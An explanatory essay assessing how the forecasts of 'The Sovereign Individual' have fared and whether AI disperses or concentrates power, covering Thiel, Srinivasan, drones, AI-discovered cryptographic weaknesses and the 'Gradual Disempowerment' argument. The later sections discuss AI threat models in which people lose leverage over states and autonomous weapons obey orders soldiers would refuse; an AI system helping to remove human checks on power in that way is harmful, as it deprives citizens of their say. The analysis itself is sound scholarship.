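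More generally, *The Sovereign Individual* predicted that the number of sovereign states would multiply. The United Nations gained 26 members between 1990 and 1994, mostly from the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, but it has gained only eight since 1997. Only three of those eight, East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan, were newly independent; the rest, such as Switzerland and Tonga, were existing countries that decided to join. The authors seem to have thought the wave of break-ups was beginning when it was ending. Weyl points out that it came before the period in which their theory called for one.

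New private jurisdictions have fared little better. Próspera, a business zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, was possible only because Honduras passed a law in 2013 allowing such zones to write many of their own rules. Congress repealed that law in 2022, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. Próspera kept operating, arguing that its status was guaranteed for 50 years, and its parent company is claiming up to $10.8 billion from Honduras, nearly a third of the country's annual output. The claim is under a trade treaty between governments, before a tribunal attached to the World Bank. In January 2026 the party that had created the zones returned to power. Próspera therefore relies on treaties, courts and an election, all part of the political system that the book predicted would disappear.

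Srinivasan's Network School, a more modest project, opened in September 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a half-empty development on reclaimed land in Malaysia, close to Singapore. Members pay to live, study and exercise together, and Srinivasan presents it as a step towards a network state. The school has no legal powers of its own. Its members live under Malaysian law and can stay only as long as Malaysia lets them.

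### Inequality and the backlash

The authors' most accurate prediction was that incomes would become "more unequal within jurisdictions and more equal between them". The *World Inequality Report 2022* finds that over two decades, the gap in average income between the richest tenth of countries and the poorest half narrowed from about 50 times to a little under 40 times, while the gap within countries between the top tenth of people and the bottom half grew from 8.5 times to 15 times. The 2026 edition finds that the top tenth of the world's population receives 53 percent of all income and the bottom half 8 percent.

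However, the reasons differ from the ones Davidson and Rees-Mogg gave. They thought people in poor countries would catch up by working online, out of reach of their incompetent governments. Much of the catching up happened in China, through factories, ports and heavy state investment. They also thought the rich would pull away because states could no longer redistribute. Weyl looked at how far taxes and benefits reduced inequality in 24 rich countries from 2005 onwards, and found no general trend.

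The description of the political reaction in chapter 9 of *The Sovereign Individual* holds up well. The book predicted hostility to free trade and immigration, and hatred of "the information elite". It expected the anger to be strongest in rich countries, among people of middling skills who were losing status rather than among the very poor. This resembles the politics of the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's two victories. The economist Dani Rodrik warned of a backlash against globalisation in the year the book was published, so the idea wasn't unique to it, but the book was specific about who would be angry and about what.

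The second half of the forecast has been less accurate. The book predicted that the reaction would peak in the early decades of the century and fade as small sovereignties proved more efficient, but there is little sign of that. The "neo-Luddite" attacks on technology have been scattered, as when people burned British phone masts in 2020 over a rumour that they spread Covid. Jacob Rees-Mogg, William's son, was a leading campaigner for Brexit. Rhodes (2021), in *The march of the sovereign individuals*, notes the irony that the campaigners won by appealing to the nation-state.

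### War and crime

Chapter 1 describes missiles and aircraft carriers as "artifacts, as imposing and useless as the last warhorse of feudalism". Governments have continued to buy them. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024, more than double the level of the late 1990s after inflation. That was 2.5 percent of world output, close to the share in the late 1990s, so states are spending more mainly because they are richer, but the theory predicted a fall. Uppsala University's conflict programme counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has brought large-scale war between states back to Europe.

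Most of those 61 conflicts were inside countries, which is closer to what *The Sovereign Individual* predicted. Its prediction about crime doesn't match the record as well, since the United Nations estimates that the world's homicide rate fell from 7.4 per 100,000 people in 1993 to 5.8 in 2021.

### Critics, admirers and China

Weyl concludes that the book is "wildly inaccurate" and challenges its fans to name any surprising conclusion that came true. Torenberg says it correctly predicted developments ranging from the iPhone to political correctness. Rhodes takes a middle position, crediting the authors with foreseeing nationalism, information warfare and the loss of middling jobs, but finding governments "remarkably resilient".

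Weyl's scorecard is right about taxes, secession and money, but it leaves out the two forecasts that did best. His introduction mentions that admirers praise the book for predicting the nationalist backlash, and he never says whether they are right. His corrections of the authors' facts are also uneven:

- The authors claimed that Peru had the fastest growth in the world in 1994, after President Fujimori closed its congress. Weyl ranks it ninth. He then says that Latin America has arguably had no successful coup since, which overlooks the Honduran army's removal of President Zelaya in 2009.
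- They wrote that as many as 90 million American adults were "woefully incompetent" at tasks like writing a letter. Weyl says the government's survey found nothing of the kind. In fact *Adult Literacy in America* (1993) did place about 90 million adults in its two lowest levels, though many of them could manage simple reading and sums. The authors exaggerated a real figure.
- They wrote that Canada's national debt exceeded its GDP. Weyl says it never has. On the International Monetary Fund's broadest measure it was about 100 percent in the mid-1990s and well above that in 2020.

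Torenberg's list has a different weakness: it mixes predictions about gadgets with predictions about politics. The Sovereign Individual predicted gadgets well. Chapter 7 describes a pocket device that serves as a bank, news that readers select for themselves, software that reads books aloud and instant translation of a phone call to Shanghai. Whether or not these ideas were new, the book's main claim was that such inventions would break the power of governments. The inventions now exist, so that claim has been fairly tested. The book says it will hardly matter if the Chinese government doesn't want the Shanghai call to take place, but China now blocks most of the foreign services that could carry it.

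Thiel concedes this in his preface to the 2020 edition of Davidson and Rees-Mogg. He says they missed "above all, the rise of China", which built its own nationalist and "profoundly statist" information age. His example is Hong Kong, which he says Communist China has "crushed". Davidson and Rees-Mogg had called it a mental model of the sort of place that would flourish. Thiel wrote this in January 2020, five months before Beijing imposed its national security law on the city. Rhodes, writing the year after the law, still counts the rise of low-tax city-states like Hong Kong among the book's successes. Hong Kong remains a low-tax financial centre, but it can't set its own political terms, which was the point of the model.

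In chapter 1, Davidson and Rees-Mogg suggested that online commerce would probably matter more to the world economy than China would over the next thirty years, a period that ends in 2027. China's economy grew from about $1 trillion in 1997 to nearly $19 trillion in 2024. Thiel nonetheless calls its rise less a refutation than "a dramatic raising of the stakes", and jokes that the Politburo must have read the book closely. It is hard to think of evidence that would count against the thesis if a strong and successful central state does not.

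### How long to wait

The best defence of the failed predictions is that they need more time, though this covers only some of them. *The Sovereign Individual* said the information revolution would happen "within a lifetime", and that some states in Asia and Latin America might last for generations. The defence is fair for the predictions about Canada and taxing capacity, which had no earlier date. It doesn't help with those about income tax after 2000, the cybereconomy in the 2010s or mass defection by 2025, because the book dated them specifically.

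If taxing capacity falls steadily over a 75-year lifetime, average OECD tax revenue should have dropped to between 25 and 27 percent of GDP by 2024, but it rose. The authors could answer that they never expected a steady fall, since chapter 9 says that this kind of change comes in sharp breaks. But a prediction of a collapse with no warning and no date can't be proved wrong until the lifetime is over, which is too late for it to be useful to an investor or anyone else.

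*The Sovereign Individual* lists some warning signs of the nation-state's decline, including secession movements, falling respect for national symbols and a violent nationalist reaction. The last two are awkward together, because weak nationalism and strong nationalism both count as evidence that the nation-state is dying. The most useful sign is a fiscal crisis in which pensions and medical costs outrun revenue, which is still possible. US federal debt held by the public rose from about 45 percent of GDP in 1997 to about 98 percent in 2024. But ageing populations and unfunded promises are enough to explain such a crisis, even if no taxpayers escape into cyberspace.

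## Does AI disperse power or concentrate it?

In The Sovereign Individual, published 25 years before ChatGPT, Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected people to employ "digital servants", programs that would carry out tasks for their owners. Gane and Burrows point to the book's forecasts of legal contracts automated by AI, news feeds selected by algorithms, and "low-cost automated agents" replacing people in steady jobs. In a passage on online warfare, Davidson and Rees-Mogg imagined that one eccentric genius with digital servants could do as much damage as a nation-state.

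In most of these examples, AI works for a private person. Davidson and Rees-Mogg gave much less thought to what a tax office could do with digital servants of its own. Their thesis holds only if AI helps people resist governments more than it helps governments watch and compel people.

Thiel discusses AI with direct reference to the book, as do Gane and Burrows. Most other writers on AI and power don't mention it, but several share its method of working out political results from how a technology changes the use of force or what rulers need.

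### Communist AI and the price of copper

In his preface to *The Sovereign Individual*, Thiel writes, "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian." He reasons that AI might solve what economists call the calculation problem, making it possible to run a whole economy from the centre.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises set out the problem in 1920. A planner building power lines, for example, can use either copper or aluminium. An aluminium cable that carries the same current weighs about half as much, but the planner also needs to know what else the country could have made with each metal. In a market, prices carry that information, because everyone with another use for copper bids for it. A state that owns all the copper receives no bids and therefore has no real prices, so Mises concluded that it couldn't tell whether it was wasting the metal. The Polish socialist Oskar Lange made an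 earlier version of Thiel's claim in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), where he answered that a computer could solve the equations of supply and demand in less than a second.

Friedrich Hayek had already made the main objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The planner's equations need data that nobody has collected, because much economic knowledge is local and soon out of date. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. AI weakens this objection, since phones, sensors and company databases now record much of what only people like the shipper used to know. But people often don't know what they would give up for something until they face a price. They also have reasons to lie to a planner, as Soviet factory managers did when they understated what their plants could produce. And if companies use AI too, they will invent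 products and change their plans faster, so the planner will have more to work out, even with better tools.

But a government can gain a lot from AI without planning the economy. A ruler who wants to tax hidden wealth only needs to know who is hiding it, and comparing bank reports with people's spending is far easier than setting the price of copper. Thiel's conclusion is also more plausible for a different reason. In a talk transcribed by Mind Matters (2021), he called AI communist "because it's centralized", then mentioned computing. Hayek's objection doesn't apply to that claim, which is about who owns the machines.

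Gane and Burrows conclude that this contrast is more a provocation than an analysis, again citing Thiel's investments. He backed OpenAI, and Palantir has a contract with Britain's National Health Service initially worth £330 million and another, worth $30 million, to build an AI system for US immigration enforcement. Daily Friend (2026), which criticises him from a libertarian position, calls him "an architect of the very Leviathan he once promised to dismantle". Both have a point about Thiel's consistency, but his investments don't count against his claim, because if AI does favour states, selling it to them should be a good business.

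Thiel has qualified the slogan since 2020 without withdrawing it. In an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he suggested that China's Communist Party might hold AI back. Even if a new technology were 80 percent likely to tighten the party's control, he said, the party might consider a 20 percent chance of loosening it too high. He added that he wasn't at all sure of this. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he said AI seemed "very concentrated on bigger companies", which might capture most of the returns.

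By 2026 Thiel was warning mainly about regulators. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that he called Pope Leo XIV, who wants governments to regulate AI, an unwitting "Chinese communist agent". *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in lectures that autumn he presented such regulation as a path to centralised control. The beliefs that AI would centralise power and that a world regulator would do so are compatible, but they support opposite policies. Someone worried mainly about communist AI would have reason to welcome regulation that slowed it.

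### Many models, few data centres

Srinivasan, who admires *The Sovereign Individual*, rejects Thiel's slogan. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, which doesn't cite the book, he argues that AI is "empirically decentralizing" because many companies have built models of similar ability, small teams can do more with them, and good open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, keep appearing. So he expects a balance of power between many combinations of people and AIs. He held an early version of this view in December 2023, when he predicted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control* that "we're all gonna have our own AI gods".

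*Personal, Private, Programmable* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes how this could work for one person. A laptop holds the owner's files in open formats, an open-weight model that can read them, and private cryptographic keys. The owner shares encrypted files with a trusted group through the group's own server or a blockchain, without going through a large company. This setup is close to the digital servant in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). Srinivasan says it is practical now because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

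He is roughly right about the delay. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by about three months on average. But the best open-weight models don't fit on a laptop. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Even if each is stored in half a byte, they take up 500 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Smaller models do catch up later, so the models a person can run at home may be about a year behind the leading ones.

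The comparison also leaves out two things that matter more for power. First, a person with a good model can run one copy or a few, while a company with a data centre can run thousands at once. Second, Epoch compared only released models, and the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which were also large, expensive and used by the military. The hobbyists who wanted to free computing from IBM succeeded because computers became small and cheap. Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrote after that success and expected the trend to continue. But the most capable AI has so far come from spending more on chips, data and energy. The essay therefore warns that concentration may be the "default path", though legislators and institutions can still choose otherwise.

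One such choice now threatens the supply of open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they couldn't import them. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but a personal AI that depends on Moonshot's next free release also depends on officials in Washington, much as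 farmers on an ancient floodplain depended on whoever controlled the irrigation.

Gane and Burrows think AI has already concentrated power. In their account, a private company installs an AI system in a public service, the service comes to depend on it, and democratic oversight arrives only after the company is hard to replace. Decisions that voters could once contest become matters of contract and technical expertise. They see the company and the state as partners in this and the public as the loser.

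A dispute in 2026 partly supports them. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

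The government evidently depended on a private supplier enough to fight over its terms, as Gane and Burrows would expect. The dispute fits their picture of aligned interests less well, because the company could refuse, though not without consequences, and the department could find another supplier. Srinivasan also gets some support, since competition between many AI companies did shift the balance of power, but towards the state. Open-weight models may also strengthen the state, because a government that dislikes a company's conditions can download such a model as easily as anyone else.

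### Cheap drones and strong states

In spring 2026 the political scientist Stephen Sims argued in *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, an essay in The New Atlantis, that AI will have opposite effects on weak and strong states. He doesn't mention Davidson and Rees-Mogg, but like them he reasons from the cost of violence to the form of government. He expects cheap drones that find their own targets to let small groups attack distant power stations and water plants. In fragile countries, he expects warlords, or companies backed by a great power, to replace governments that can't stop them. The model for the companies is the Hudson's Bay Company, which governed much of what is now Canada under a British charter.

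Sims expects strong states to respond by tightening their borders and using AI to watch their citizens and replace much of their bureaucracy. Sims compares them to the Catholic Church after the Reformation, which lost much of Europe but became more centralised and better organised. Customary freedoms would suffer, and Sims predicts that liberals and libertarians will call the result a technological police state, adding that "they will be right".

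The essay opens with two attacks from June 2025. Ukraine used photographs of a museum aircraft to train drones to recognise bombers and their weakest points, then smuggled the drones deep into Russia in cargo trucks. Israel launched drones from inside Iran against radars and missile sites, and used AI to help select the targets. Sims presents the attacks as evidence of what small groups will soon be able to do, but governments carried out both, and they relied on expensive intelligence services to get the cheap drones into position. Ukraine's president said his country's operation took more than eighteen months to prepare.

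Syria offers better support for half of the argument. In late 2024 the rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used home-made attack drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad. A small force with cheap weapons defeated a fragile state, then took over the ministries and began to govern. A similar attack would probably do much less to a rich state, which can pay for jammers, investigators and drones of its own.

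If Sims is right, Davidson and Rees-Mogg were wrong about which states are most at risk. They expected rich welfare states to break up because those states tax the most, whereas Sims expects the damage in places that already collect little tax. They also didn't weight their megapolitical factors, which makes the effect of drones hard to predict, as it did with the machine gun. Cheap attack should favour large governments, but wide dispersal of the weapons should favour small ones.

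### The December cryptography findings

The book's case for cheap protection rests mainly on encryption, so a more direct test of it is whether AI can break ciphers. *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* describes cryptography as "roughly what AI can't do" and says that AI provably can't solve cryptographic equations. But no such proof exists for the ciphers in everyday use. People trust them because many clever attackers have looked for a shortcut and failed. Trying every key would take billions of years, but an attacker who found a shortcut wouldn't need to.

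On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a software update that keeps the same method won't remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

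OpenAI and Anthropic withheld nearly everything else about the flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies named no algorithm and won't publish their methods. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". The companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, which prove that an owner has authorised a payment.

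According to the joint statement, the weaknesses don't extend to the post-quantum standards that NIST, the US standards agency, adopted to resist future quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics. The main ones rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, while older methods of exchanging keys and signing messages mostly rely on factoring large numbers or on elliptic curves. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

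Switching to different mathematics doesn't guarantee security, because researchers are using AI on the newer methods too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was at risk. In November, the company published a separate attack on some lattice problems, which would need a quantum computer to run. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that this attack doesn't break NIST's standards, but the panel expects it to improve.

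This doesn't mean that governments can now open everyone's wallet. Encryption may even become stronger, because users have been warned and have something to switch to. But Davidson and Rees-Mogg's argument assumed that mathematics would protect a rich recluse as well as it protects a spy agency. Here, two companies and one government learned where the protection was weak before anyone else did. Until other people switch, whoever knows the method has an advantage over them, and new standards can't protect old messages that someone has already copied. Bitcoin owners can't switch until the network agrees on a new kind of signature, and then each owner would have to move their coins.

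Srinivasan himself has given up part of the premise that protection takes few resources. In June 2026 he said that AI will probably break into anything in the cloud that it can, because an attacker has to succeed only once. He expects blockchains to suffer a wave of attacks and then become the most trustworthy systems, because the money on them rewards anyone who finds a flaw. That is plausible for bugs that attackers exploit in public, but less so for weaknesses that their finders have good reasons to keep secret.

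### A state that doesn't need its people

Governments have usually needed their people for labour, taxes and soldiers. Tilly's bargain, in which rulers gave up some power in return for money and men, depended on this. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could end this need. Both predict how rulers will behave from what they need, as *The Sovereign Individual* does, though neither builds on that book.

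*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they can't run without them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist and soldiers can refuse to fire. If AI does more and more of the work, these threats weaken, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans a coup. Companies and governments adopt AI because their competitors do. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

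*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this to the resource curse. Some governments with large oil revenues neglect schools and political rights because their income doesn't depend on a productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same kind of income. Their remedies include spreading AI widely enough for ordinary people to remain economically useful, which is close to what Srinivasan wants.

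A simple calculation shows how this reverses the book's conclusion. Suppose the imaginary ruler collects 40,000 from 1,000 equal taxpayers. If 300 of them leave, the ruler loses 12,000, or 30 percent of the revenue, and has good reason to offer better terms. But if AI companies in the same territory pay another 360,000, the same 300 departures reduce revenue by only 3 percent. People are as free to leave as before, but threatening to do so gives them little bargaining power. Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought that technology would turn citizens into customers, but on this argument governments would no longer need most citizens' taxes.

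Governments would still have reason to court the owners of the AI companies, so the book's thesis might hold for a few dozen people. But these owners depend on data centres, which are large buildings connected to power lines, and they can't encrypt them or carry them abroad. This makes them vulnerable in the way early farmers were, who couldn't leave with their fields as foragers could with their spears.

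The strongest reply to both works is that governments have reasons to look after people besides needing them. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who don't work or fight but do vote. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a fund for the whole country. Drago and Laine discuss Norway and credit its strong institutions. Researchers also dispute the resource curse itself. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that oil has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such general effect.

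This reply is convincing for countries that already have good institutions, as long as the people with weapons obey election results. So far, that has depended on what large numbers of soldiers were willing to do. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Autonomous weapons would carry out such an order unless someone designed them not to. Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed over limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses of AI that would do most to let a government rule without the consent of its citizens and soldiers.

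No rich state is near that point yet. Income taxes and social contributions, which fall mostly on people who work, still bring in about half of all tax revenue in OECD countries. If that share fell steadily while total revenue held up, it would be an early sign that governments were starting to need their people less.
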